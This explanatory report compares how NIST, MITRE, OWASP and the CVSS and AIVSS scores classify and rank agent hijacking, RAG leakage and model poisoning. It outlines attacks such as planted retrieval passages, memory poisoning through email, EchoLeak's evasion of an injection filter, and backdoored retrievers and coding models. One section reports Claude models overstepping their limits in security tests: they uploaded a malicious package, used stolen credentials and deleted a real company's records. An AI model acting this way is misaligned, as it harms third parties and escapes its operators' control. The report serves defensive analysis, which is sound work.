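The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues first separates predictive AI, such as a spam filter, from generative AI, such as a chatbot. It covers adversarial inputs mainly under predictive AI, where it calls the attacks "evasion". For generative AI it sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and by what the attacker controls:

- Control of training data allows data poisoning.
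- Control of the model allows model poisoning.
- Access to the chat window or programming interface allows direct prompting attacks, including direct prompt injection.
- Control of documents or web pages that the model will read allows indirect prompt injection.

NIST treats both data poisoning and model poisoning as supply chain attacks, because the harm comes from data or a model that the victim got from someone else. It uses "model poisoning" only when the attacker controls the model itself.

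RAG leakage and agent hijacking have no separate entries in NIST's index of attacks. Vassilev and colleagues discuss the theft of retrieved text under both direct prompting and indirect prompt injection. In the section on integrity, they describe hijacking as one use of indirect prompt injection. They cover indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy because attackers can use it against all three.

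This supports the view that the five names don't belong on one list of alternatives. But the taxonomy covers only attacks, so it leaves out accidental leaks, such as when an honest employee receives the payroll figures by mistake.

### Where MITRE disagrees

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, describes an attack as a chain of techniques, each serving a purpose such as gaining access or stealing data, so it doesn't need to assign a whole incident to one category. It also uses several terms differently from NIST.

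MITRE's "Poison AI Model" covers both changing a model's weights directly and training it on poisoned data. NIST would call the second data poisoning, and MITRE confusingly also has a separate entry for poisoning training data. Both methods are model poisoning in the broad sense.

In July 2026 MITRE added a technique that doesn't fit neatly into even the broad sense. Some model files include the template that software uses to build each prompt. An attacker can hide instructions in that template without changing any weights. The victim downloads the file just as they would a poisoned model, and replacing it fixes the problem. A scanner that examines only the weights would miss the hidden instructions, but a checksum of the whole file would reveal the change.

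NIST and MITRE also classify documents planted in a retrieval store differently. NIST puts them under indirect prompt injection, while MITRE has a separate technique, "RAG Poisoning", and notes that the planted text may contain false information, instructions or both. For leakage, MITRE's closest technique is "RAG Databases", which covers an attacker prompting the assistant to retrieve private data but doesn't cover stolen embeddings.

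### Documents planted in a retrieval store

In 2024 Wei Zou and colleagues introduced PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants passages in a document store to change the answer to a chosen question. One part of each passage resembles the question closely enough for the search to find the passage, and the other part states the attacker's answer as fact.

The attack succeeds if the search returns the planted text and the model then believes it:

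P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(believed, if retrieved)

*Architecture Matters* (2026) reports that PoisonedRAG succeeded more than 90% of the time on several models and datasets. The attackers planted five passages per question, and the system retrieved five. If all five planted passages were closer to the question than any genuine one, the model received only those five and had no genuine passage to check them against.

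CorruptRAG, a later attack, is therefore more worrying. It planted only one passage per question, leaving up to four places for genuine ones, and still succeeded 95% to 97% of the time on one dataset. One version labelled the correct answer as outdated so that the model would ignore any genuine passages containing it. To succeed 95% of the time overall, the planted passage must be retrieved at least 95% of the time, and the model must produce the planted answer in at least 95% of those cases.

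These rates may not carry over to every store. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a reproduction of PoisonedRAG in which success fell as the store grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand. A likely reason is that a larger store holds more genuine passages on the same question. Documents on unrelated subjects would hardly compete with the poisoned ones, so a large company's system could still be easy to fool on a subject that only one of its files covers. Attacks have also improved. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InceptionRAG*, report success rates above 80% across three datasets and three models under strict limits on the attacker. Because their attack relies on logical links between documents, they also propose a defence that isolates the documents from one another.

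A false passage can also change what an agent does. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) tested agents that look for security flaws using a store of 8,651 public write-ups. The researchers wrote articles that looked like normal security advice but contained a false claim and no instructions to the model. Each article took 30 to 60 minutes to write. The targets included 11 practice challenges in which the agent had to break into a system.

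When the agent had no competing write-up, it adopted the false claim in all five challenges tested with Claude and all nine tested with GPT-5.3 and with Gemini. The false claim led agents to dismiss a real flaw in four of the nine challenges and to pursue the wrong target in three others. These results come from conditions that favoured the attacker, and they don't measure how often a planted article would work on the open web.

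Park and colleagues found that the agent's ability to check the claim mattered most. In one full test, the agent retrieved the false article but rejected it because the program's own code contradicted it. In another, the claim concerned an outside component that the agent couldn't inspect, and the agent accepted it. A newer version of Claude also rejected some claims that an older one had accepted. For these agents, the success of an attack usually depended on whether the agent accepted the false claim rather than on whether it retrieved the article.

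Planting documents is corpus poisoning, not model poisoning, because the model's weights stay the same and deleting the documents removes the problem. It is also prompt injection if the documents contain instructions for the model, but not if they contain only false information.

NIST's broader use of "indirect prompt injection" is reasonable for judging who could carry out the attack, since planting false information takes the same access as planting an instruction. It is less helpful for choosing a defence, because a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would ignore planted instructions but still rely on planted false information. The company has to compare independent sources and control who can add documents to defend against false information.

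The security agents in Park and colleagues' tests were deceived, not hijacked. They kept working on their user's task but did it badly because they relied on a false claim. A missed flaw may still harm the user as much as a hijack would.

### False entries in an agent's memory

Many assistants keep notes between conversations, such as a user's preferences. MITRE points out that ordinary conversation controls this memory, so an attacker can add notes through direct or indirect prompt injection. Suppose a supplier's email gets the assistant to record that the supplier has changed its bank account. When an employee asks the assistant to pay an invoice a month later, it uses the attacker's account number, even though the email may be gone by then.

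The email was a prompt injection, because the model obeyed it and wrote the note. The note is memory poisoning, which works like corpus poisoning except that the store holds the agent's own notes. The note contains no instruction, so the agent that pays the invoice is deceived, like the security agents. If the note had told the agent to copy every new contract to an outsider, the agent would be hijacked each time it obeyed.

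*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) groups poisoned memories with poisoned documents because both can affect many later sessions. MITRE groups poisoned memories with poisoned chat threads, as attacks on an agent's context. In a shared thread, one person's message can influence what the agent later does for everyone else.

Grouping memories with documents is more useful for repair because the company can delete a bad note without retraining anything. However, someone first has to find the note and any later notes the agent based on it. Memory poisoning therefore lasts longer than a normal injection but is much easier to undo than model poisoning.

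The evidence on how long such attacks last is limited. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 experimental studies of attacks on agents, all with published code, data or other materials. Attacks on memory were among the better covered, but few studies followed an attack over a long period.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, the zero-click theft of data from Microsoft's Copilot, fits four of the five terms. The outcome was RAG leakage, and the technique was indirect prompt injection. The email that carried the injection was also an adversarial input, because the attackers worded it to get past Microsoft's injection filter, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, much as spammers disguise messages to get past a spam filter.

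Whether EchoLeak was also a hijack depends on how much of an agent Copilot was. Copilot carried out an outsider's task, but only by searching and writing an answer, which puts EchoLeak at the mild end of hijacking. One of the later ReLeak attacks made Copilot run code, which is closer to a full hijack.

MITRE's catalogue contains a case whose details match EchoLeak and breaks it into 12 steps. Blocking any necessary step would have stopped the theft, so the list is more useful to a defender than a single label. If the incident needs one main label, RAG leakage is the best choice because it describes the harm.

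### A poisoned model inside a coding agent

In the poisoned coding agents that Microsoft's researchers described, model poisoning leads to agent hijacking. CAISI's definition of hijacking would exclude this case because it requires an indirect prompt injection. That seems too narrow, since the user has lost control of the agent either way.

A poisoned model's trigger can make the attack look like prompt injection. If an attacker puts the trigger in a file that the agent reads, text from an outsider makes the agent do something harmful. But the text contains no instruction that a clean model could follow, because the harmful behavior is in the poisoned model's weights. A filter that searches incoming text for commands would probably miss the trigger, especially if the trigger is an ordinary file path.

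The repair also differs, because deleting the file stops one attack, but a poisoned model will respond to the next file with the same trigger. Limits on what the agent may do help in both cases, because they apply to its actions whatever caused them.

Poisoning can affect the search component of a RAG system. Tran and colleagues describe TrojanRAG, which trains a backdoor into the model that finds documents. When a question contains the trigger, the search returns the attacker's text. This is model poisoning, although the model that writes the answer is not poisoned. They also use "backdoor" for attacks that leave the weights unchanged and instead plant documents that the search finds only when the question contains a trigger. Those attacks are corpus poisoning despite the name, and deleting the documents ends them.

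### Agents that did harm without an attacker

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

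The results resemble a hijack, but no outsider had redirected the models. Anthropic found that they were still trying to solve their assigned exercise. It blames biased reasoning, in which a model dismissed evidence that its surroundings were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task. When the investigators edited the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model still took harmful actions unless the evidence was unmistakable.

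These cases should be classed as misaligned behaviour combined with a configuration mistake, not as any of the five threats. NIST's taxonomy likewise leaves out failures that happen without an adversary. The owners of the 15 systems might reasonably call what happened an attack, but the agent itself carried it out.

The distinction affects both defence and investigation. A prompt-injection filter would have had nothing to block in the four incidents, whereas Anthropic believes that cutting the tests off from the internet would have prevented them all. An investigator can't conclude that someone hijacked an agent just because a log shows it using stolen credentials. The investigator also needs to find the text, altered file or poisoned model that redirected the agent.

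In a simulated version of the test, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the test was a simulation.

### How far is "distinct" justified?

Model poisoning is arguably the most distinct of the three. It happens at a different stage, usually outlasts any single conversation, and can be fixed only by repairing or replacing the model. A company could block every prompt injection and still run a poisoned model. Model poisoning overlaps with adversarial inputs only in the trigger.

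RAG leakage is distinct from prompt injection when the fault lies in the search or the storage, as with the intern's question or a stolen index. When an outsider's email makes the assistant send documents out, the leak is the result of prompt injection, and preventing it takes the same defences as preventing a hijack.

Agent hijacking is the hardest of the three to separate from prompt injection because most hijacks begin with an injection. The separate name is still useful because it draws attention to the agent's tools. The same hidden paragraph could spoil a summary in the company's first assistant and cause the third to send out the company's supplier contracts.

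Drawing on 66 studies, Baek and colleagues label each threat by the part of the system it affects, the boundary it crosses, the security property it violates and the type of agent researchers have tested it on. A threat can have several labels of each kind, so it doesn't have to fit into one category. MITRE's chains record the order of events, which the labels don't, so an incident report would benefit from both. A count by name could include EchoLeak under four of the five headings, and this overlap is also a problem for any ranking that treats the headings as separate.

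## How do published lists rank the three?

The best-known ranking of AI security risks is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers software built on large language models (LLMs). It comes from OWASP, the non-profit that also runs the AI Exchange. OWASP (2026) published the third edition in August 2026 and credits it to hundreds of AI security experts. The table is based on a comparison of all three editions by Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for agents. It uses the current names for the risks, some of which have changed since 2023.

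| Entry | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |

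Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its job needs. Unbounded consumption includes attacks that run up the owner's computing bill. Hidden context exposure means leaking the system prompt and other text that users aren't supposed to see. Improper output handling happens when other software uses the model's output without checking it.

Poisoning has dropped one place in each edition, but the latest drop is weak evidence that security teams are less worried about it. Excessive agency rose from sixth in 2025 to third in 2026, which pushed supply chain from third to fourth and poisoning from fourth to fifth.

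Excessive agency rose because companies now use models differently. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told the security company ReversingLabs that when the list began, most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools, but agents with memory and access to files are now normal. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, doubts that the entry belongs so high. He argues that an AI system needs a lot of agency to find and repair its own security flaws, so restricting it could make it less secure. His argument challenges the usual remedy more than the ranking, because an agent with wide permissions can do more damage if someone hijacks it, even if those permissions are also useful.

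### The vote and the incidents

OWASP based earlier editions of its list entirely on practitioners' judgement. For 2026 it also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to read these records, and that 6,639 of them had enough detail to sort into categories. The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project's leaders said they didn't want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of so many practitioners.

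Their caution is reasonable. The classifiers left out 1,075 records, or 14% of the total. Prompt injection fell outside the top ten on incidents, so OWASP must have had at least 11 categories. If each incident went into only one of them, the average category held at most

6,639 ÷ 11 ≈ 604

incidents. There were therefore more unsorted records than incidents in an average category, and the order could change if most of them belonged to one or two categories.

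The choice of databases probably matters more. A vulnerability database mainly lists flaws in products that many organisations use. If the company in the running example discovers that its assistant ignores the permissions on the payroll folder, it will fix the fault and has little reason to tell anyone outside. Such RAG leakage may therefore be common but leave few public records, and a backdoor that nobody has triggered leaves none. But anyone who checks a chatbot's false statement can see that it is wrong, and it may end up in the news, which could help explain why misinformation ranked near the top on incidents.

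A raw count also gives every incident the same weight, whether the assistant revealed one lunch invitation or the whole company's salaries. Because the count measures how often incidents are recorded, severity can affect the ranking only through the vote, and each practitioner may have weighed it differently.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) identifies two sharp disagreements between the vote and the incidents, over prompt injection and misinformation. Poisoning and embedding weaknesses therefore probably ranked fairly similarly on both. Poisoning could do so despite hardly any confirmed cases of planted behaviour in a model in use, because a vulnerability database records flaws that would allow an attack as well as attacks that happened, and OWASP's poisoning entry covers more than models with backdoors.

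### One threat, several entries

None of the three threats matches a single entry in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. Agent hijacking falls partly under prompt injection. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from the Japanese technology company NTTデータ先端技術, quotes an OWASP example in which an attacker plants text in a support ticket or feedback form. A user's model then acts on the text with the user's permissions, which are greater than the attacker's, for instance by copying out a database.

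Hijacking also falls under excessive agency, which covers the damage an agent can do once something has gone wrong. Respan notes that this entry applies whatever caused the model to misbehave, so it would include the Claude models that broke into real systems during security tests, although nobody had hijacked them.

Model poisoning belongs mainly to the fifth entry, which also includes corpus poisoning. A poisoned model or adapter that a company downloads also falls under the fourth entry, supply chain problems.

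RAG leakage is the hardest to place because it fits more than one entry. Respan lists retrieved passages, embeddings, logs and response times among the ways data can escape under sensitive information disclosure. The entry on vector and embedding weaknesses covers the recovery of text from embeddings, searches that ignore permissions and leaks between customers who share a store. An SC Media article produced with OWASP says an attacker may be able to infer what is in other customers' documents even when the system checks who is logged in. If the assistant reveals internal policy text it retrieved for its own guidance, the leak also counts as hidden context exposure.

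| Threat | Entries that cover it | Possible places |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | Prompt injection; excessive agency | 1 or 3 |
| RAG leakage | Sensitive information disclosure; hidden context exposure; vector and embedding weaknesses | 2, 8 or 9 |
| Model poisoning | Supply chain; data and model poisoning | 4 or 5 |

Hijacking ranks above poisoning whichever of the list's entries one matches to them, but leakage can come first, second or last. Leakage is first if it counts as disclosure and hijacking counts as excessive agency, and last if leakage counts as an embedding weakness. Someone could therefore cite this list to argue either that leakage is worse than poisoning or that poisoning is worse.

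Ranking RAG leakage second is generous, because the category in second place, sensitive information disclosure, also includes many leaks that don't involve a document store. In the typical case described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, users accidentally enter private data that the model later reveals in conversations with other people.

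A risk's rank also depends on how OWASP divides the risks into entries. Suppose there were 900 disclosure incidents, 300 of them involving retrieval, and 400 poisoning incidents. Ranked by incidents, a single disclosure entry would come above poisoning, but a separate entry for retrieval leaks would come below it, even though the attacks and harm were the same. OWASP mostly avoided adding entries in 2026. For example, it put instructions hidden in images under prompt injection, and fine-tuning that removes a model's safety training under poisoning. This keeps the guide short, but it means an entry's rank depends partly on how many risks OWASP has included in it.

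The entries also differ in kind. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, the Taiwanese engineer Eric (2026) describes a diagram in OWASP's document that arranges them in three rings. The outer ring holds the ways into a system, and the centre holds the final impacts. Between them are four amplifiers, which turn a small failure into a large one: excessive agency, hidden context exposure, embedding weaknesses and improper output handling. An attack can pass through all three rings, as when an injected instruction makes an agent with too many permissions send out private data. Eric concludes that no single order of repair suits everyone, because each company first has to decide which impact it can least tolerate.

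### Why prompt injection stayed first

Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten if the list were based on incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which security teams put so much money and work into stopping injection that few clean exploits reach a public database. On this view, the danger would be obvious without those defences.

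OpenAI's internal tests give this some support, because indirect injections succeeded far less often against GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had trained to resist them. The tests show that defences prevent some injections, but not how many attacks on real companies defences have stopped.

Practitioners may also overrate the threat. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that security professionals are used to thinking about risks that involve an attacker. They put misinformation near the bottom of the vote even though it came near the top on incidents. Before looking at the list, Eric wrote down the three biggest risks he could think of: injection, excessive permissions and revealing too much. He didn't think of supply chain or poisoning. He is only one engineer, but a vote of people who think as he does would favour the threats they meet in everyday work.

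Commercial interest could push in the same direction. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems…*, points out that Wilson, who co-led the list, works for a security company, Exabeam. That is a reason to want the figures behind the ranking, but hardly evidence that the ranking is wrong.

Wilson also told ReversingLabs that practitioners now consider injection unavoidable, and that attackers are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If so, defences can't be stopping nearly all injections, which is hard to reconcile with OWASP's explanation. Defences could still be limiting what a model can do after an injection, so that many injections succeed but cause too little harm for anyone to report.

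The low count might also reflect how the classifiers labelled incidents. If an email containing injected instructions makes an assistant send out supplier contracts, the incident could count as injection, excessive agency or disclosure. A classifier that has to choose one label may base it on the outcome, because incident reports often describe what was lost more clearly than how the attacker got in. Injection would then rank low on incidents even if it had caused many of those counted under other categories.

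The number of recorded incidents can't separate these explanations, because it depends on three things at once:

recorded incidents = attempts × success rate × share recorded

Suppose one successful attack in ten gets recorded. A million attempts with a success rate of 0.01% would produce 100 successful attacks and ten records, and so would a thousand attempts with a success rate of 10%. The second count is low because there are few attempts, while the first is low because defences stop almost all of them. If those defences failed and the success rate rose to 10%, 100,000 attacks would succeed.

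Logs of blocked attempts from the large AI providers would help to tell these cases apart, but comparing similar assistants with strong and weak defences would help more. If the weakly defended ones suffered many injections, that would suggest OWASP is right, while few injections would suggest that practitioners overrate the threat. The comparison would have to include private incident records, since a company with weak defences may also be bad at noticing and reporting attacks. To check the labelling, OWASP could have people record the cause and outcome of a sample of incidents and count how often injection is listed as the cause.

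Until someone collects such data, the defence effect is plausible but unproven. It also needs independent support, because people could use a similar argument to treat a shortage of incidents as evidence of danger for almost any risk that companies spend money on. The attacks on the coding agent Cline and the websites that Zscaler found show that attackers do try injection in the real world, but not how often.

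Even if OWASP is right, the incident record could still be the better guide for some decisions. Injection could rank first by the harm it would do without filters, but twelfth by the harm it still does with them in place. A company thinking of removing its injection filter needs the first ranking, while one deciding where to spend additional money needs the second.

### What a weighted average would give

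The incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking, so one might expect a result as bad as injection's to cost it first place. Suppose that OWASP simply averaged each entry's rank in the vote and its rank on incidents. Suppose also that injection came first in the vote and 12th on incidents, while disclosure came second on both. If the incidents have weight w, the averages are:

- injection: (1 − w) × 1 + w × 12 = 1 + 11w
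- disclosure: (1 − w) × 2 + w × 2 = 2

Injection's average rank is 1 + 11w, which is below disclosure's average of 2 only if the weight w is less than 1/11, or about 9%. At the actual weight of 25%, injection averages 3.75, so disclosure ranks first.

The 12th place is an assumption, but the result doesn't depend on it. Even 11th, the best possible position outside the top ten, would give injection an average of 3.5. Disclosure would beat that if it had come third on both measures. Invicti reports that the vote and the incidents fully agree on disclosure, so it is unlikely to have placed much lower. OWASP therefore can't have simply averaged ranks.

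It could have averaged scores, which preserve the size of a lead. Imagine that both the vote and the incidents give each entry up to 100 points, and that injection gets 95 in the vote and 5 on incidents, while disclosure gets 60 and 90. The totals are:

- injection: 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 5 = 72.5
- disclosure: 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 90 = 67.5

Injection ranks first, but disclosure would have won with a total of 82.5 if it had scored 80 in the vote. With these weights, injection stays first as long as its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit on incidents. Readers would need the scores to tell how secure its first place is.

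The project's leaders describe the effect of the incident data more loosely, saying that a quarter of the weight is enough to move an entry by a "tier" if belief and evidence are far apart. Injection's two ranks are at least ten places apart, so if a tier is a group of several places, injection should have dropped out of the top group. Invicti calls the defence effect the main reason that injection kept first place, which suggests that the leaders' interpretation may have mattered as well as the arithmetic.

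The evidence for excessive agency's third place looks firmer. In a September announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, a supporter of the project, said that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency. Both measures could still be wrong, but because they agree, the entry's rank depends little on how OWASP weighted them. The case for ranking hijacking highly is therefore stronger if it rests on excessive agency rather than prompt injection, even though excessive agency ranks lower.

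### Other lists

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to Respan, the LLM list covers a model that is one component of an application, while the agent list covers the risks that arise once the model can call tools, keep memories between sessions and have effects elsewhere. In the running example, the second assistant, which answers from documents, falls under the LLM list. The third assistant falls under both because it sends email and runs programs.

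On the agent list, "agent goal hijack" is first, supply chain vulnerabilities are fourth and "memory and context poisoning" is sixth. A poisoned model fits better under supply chain than under the sixth entry, which covers an agent's notes and the documents it retrieves. RAG leakage has no entry of its own, and the list hardly deals with it except as a consequence of other failures. Hijacking's first place can't be weighed against disclosure's second place on the LLM list, because neither list compares the two directly.

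An older survey, published in 2020 by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft, produced a different order. They interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning, and more organisations named data poisoning than any other attack as the one that would affect them most. The researchers thought this might be partly because of the famous case of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016. The sample was small, and the interviews took place before companies used agents built on language models, so the result is weak evidence of the order today. But it suggests that people may vote for whichever attack has recently had the most attention, and agents have had a great deal of it in 2026.

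The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues and MITRE's catalogue classify attacks without ranking them by importance. NIST's 2024 risk profile for generative AI lists its 12 risks alphabetically.

An unranked, alphabetical list avoids the mapping problem and suits an agency whose readers include hospitals, banks and software companies with very different systems. But it doesn't help a security team with a limited budget decide what to deal with first. OWASP's ranking is a reasonable starting point for such a team, provided the team checks which entries its own system is exposed to. The company's first assistant, which only chats, has no document store to leak and no agent to hijack, so the fifth entry matters more than the third for that version.

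## Can a severity score settle the order?

Neither CVSS nor AIVSS can put the three threats in order. CVSS is the severity score that security teams use for flaws in all kinds of software, and AIVSS is OWASP's extension of it for AI agents. Both rate one flaw in one system, but a threat such as agent hijacking covers flaws from near the bottom of the scale to the top. OWASP's Top 10 does rank broad categories, but it uses votes and incident counts instead of severity scores.

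### What CVSS measures

To score a flaw under CVSS 4.0, the newest version, an assessor answers a fixed set of questions. Some concern how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw, including whether the attack works over the internet or only from the local network, and whether it requires an account or a user's involvement. The others concern the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the flawed system and in other systems. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) explains that a calculator condenses the answers into a six-digit code and looks it up in a table of 270 scores. Scores run from 0 to 10. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), which compares four scoring systems, a flaw is Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0.

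Severity in CVSS means more than impact, because a flaw scores lower if it is hard to exploit. In one example OWASP scored for AIVSS, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent that runs a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts down a city's water supply. The CVSS score is only 6.9, or Medium. The attacker needs a trusted laptop on the plant's own network, which lowers the score.

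CVSS doesn't measure risk either, as NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states. The score usually published, the base score, describes the worst case without accounting for any particular customer's system. Companies can refine it with threat metrics, which cover whether attackers are using the flaw, and environmental metrics, which cover their own setup. The calculator assumes the worst for any of these metrics a company leaves blank, according to *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the official specification from FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS. The *cvss v40 user guide* (2023) therefore advises against relying on the base score alone.

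A severity score depends on questions, such as what access the attacker needs, that have clear answers for a single flaw but not for a class of threat. For RAG leakage, the attacker might need an ordinary account, access to the stored embeddings or, as with EchoLeak, only the ability to send an email. The damage varies just as much, so any single score for RAG leakage would apply only to the case the assessor had in mind.

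Assessors can disagree even about a single flaw. Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database gave EchoLeak scores that fall in different severity bands.

### How AIVSS adds the agent

A flaw can do more harm in an agent than in ordinary software. OWASP gives the example of an SQL injection with a CVSS score of 8.0. In a passive reporting tool it is dangerous, but in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor it could be catastrophic. AIVSS raises the score to reflect this. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March 19, 2026, and it appears to be the latest. The formula is

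AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

- F is the sum of ten traits of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The traits are autonomy, powerful tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory, changing identities, contact with other agents, and the ability to modify itself.
- T reflects how mature the attack is. It is 1.00 if attackers are already using it, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated it, and 0.50 if it is only theoretical.
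- M reflects the defences. It is 1.00 if they are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong and tested.

The term 10 − CVSS is the gap between the CVSS score and the maximum of 10, and the agent's traits add part of that gap to the score. The CVSS score has to come from version 4.0, which rates damage to other systems separately. This matters because a hijacked agent can often reach many other systems.

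### Four examples recomputed

OWASP scores one example for each of its ten categories of agent risk, always with T = 0.97 and M = 1. The table shows the four examples closest to the threats compared here.

| Example | CVSS | F | Calculation | AIVSS | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse through injected instructions | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.4 + 0.6 × 0.90 × 0.97 | 9.9 | Critical |
| Compromised library | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.3 + 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.97 | 9.7 | Critical |
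| Poisoned retrieval store | 5.8 | 7.5 | 5.8 + 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 | 8.9 | High |
| Gradual goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 | 7.1 | High |

In the tool misuse example, an attacker gives malicious instructions to an agent on the public internet, and the agent uses its programming tools to infect the company's internal systems. In the goal manipulation example, an attacker slowly steers an online assistant towards giving inaccurate answers. Both are agent hijacking if the term covers attackers who type the instructions themselves. Yet their CVSS scores are 7.3 points apart, and after the adjustment for agents they rank first and last of the four. The choice of scenario affects the score more than the category does.

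Neither of the other two examples is a clear case of model poisoning or RAG leakage. The compromised library is ordinary malicious code that runs when the agent starts and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In the retrieval example, a disgruntled employee corrupts the document store of a public relations agent, which then leaks internal data. This is corpus poisoning, and OWASP rates the loss of confidentiality as low because the leak is incidental.

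OWASP mentions model poisoning as one form of goal manipulation but never scores it. A poisoned model that a company downloads would fit the supply chain category equally well, so someone who borrowed a score from the closest example could choose either 7.1 or 9.7.

The traits also leave room for judgement. OWASP gives the goal manipulation example the full point for self-modification because the assistant "updates its own goal state". But under OWASP's rubric, an agent gets the full point only if it can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code. An agent that can change only its own prompts or settings gets half a point. With half a point here, F falls to 6.0 and the score to 6.7, which is Medium instead of High.

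OWASP's contributors seem to consider goal manipulation more severe than its low score suggests. In a December 2025 survey, they rated it among the most severe of the ten risks, close behind access control failures, and placed supply chain risk in the middle. But OWASP's main list, which it says runs from most to least severe as judged by experts, puts goal manipulation last. The survey's average ratings spanned only 31% of the possible range, so they give little support to any exact order.

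### What the formula does to differences

AIVSS pushes scores together near the top of the scale. If F is 6.5 and T is 0.97, each extra point of CVSS adds only

1 − 0.65 × 0.97 = 0.3695

to the result. The library and goal manipulation examples have exactly these values, so the 7.2 points between their CVSS scores shrink to about 2.7. With the same values, any flaw with a CVSS score of at least 1.8 comes out High or Critical. No example in OWASP's document has an F below 6.5.

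The agent's traits also affect the score least when the flaw is most severe. If the agent's owner in the tool misuse example required a person to approve every action, autonomy would drop from 1 to 0 and F from 9.0 to 8.0. The score would still round to 9.9, because a CVSS score of 9.4 leaves only 0.6 points for all ten traits combined. Requiring approval could lower the score noticeably only if the assessor also counted it as a mitigation.

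Mitigation has a much larger effect. With M at 0.67, the highest possible score is 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, so no flaw behind strong defences can be rated above Medium. The tool misuse example drops from 9.9 to 6.6, below the 7.1 of an undefended assistant that gives inaccurate answers. It also falls well below its own CVSS score, which OWASP describes as a floor. A company that fixes only High and Critical flaws would leave this one unfixed, even though an attack that got through would still take over its internal systems.

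Strong defences make an attack much less likely to succeed, which could justify a large discount, but the formula then mixes likelihood into a figure that many readers will take for severity. OWASP calls the 0.67 value provisional and wants to revise it as companies report how well their defences work.

By contrast, evidence of real attacks has hardly any effect on the score. Moving from a laboratory demonstration to active use by criminals raises T from 0.97 to 1.00, which adds at most 0.3 points. OWASP's reason is that attacks on agents are often just text, which anyone can copy, and that AI can quickly turn a published demonstration into a working attack. This is convincing for prompt injection but less so for model poisoning, which takes more than copying text. AIVSS would score model poisoning almost as if attackers were already using it, despite the lack of confirmed cases.

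Changes to the formula can matter more than any fact about the flaw. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, used AIVSS 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score and the sum of the traits. A flaw with a CVSS score of 8.9 and a trait sum of 5.0 scored

(8.9 + 5.0)/2 × 0.97 ≈ 6.7

For the same inputs, version 0.8 would give 8.9 + 1.1 × 0.5 × 0.97 ≈ 9.4. The flaw moves from Medium to Critical without any change in the software, though the comparison is slightly rough because the two versions define one of the ten traits differently. Version 0.8 also corrects an oddity in the old formula, which could give a flaw a lower score because it was found in an agent.

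### Scores that only give an order

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so a higher score indicates a worse flaw but the distance between two scores has no fixed meaning. The step from 5 to 6 may represent far less harm than the step from 9 to 10. OWASP therefore tells assessors not to average scores and to compare bands instead of decimals. On this reading, the tool misuse example at 9.9 and the library at 9.7 are equally severe.

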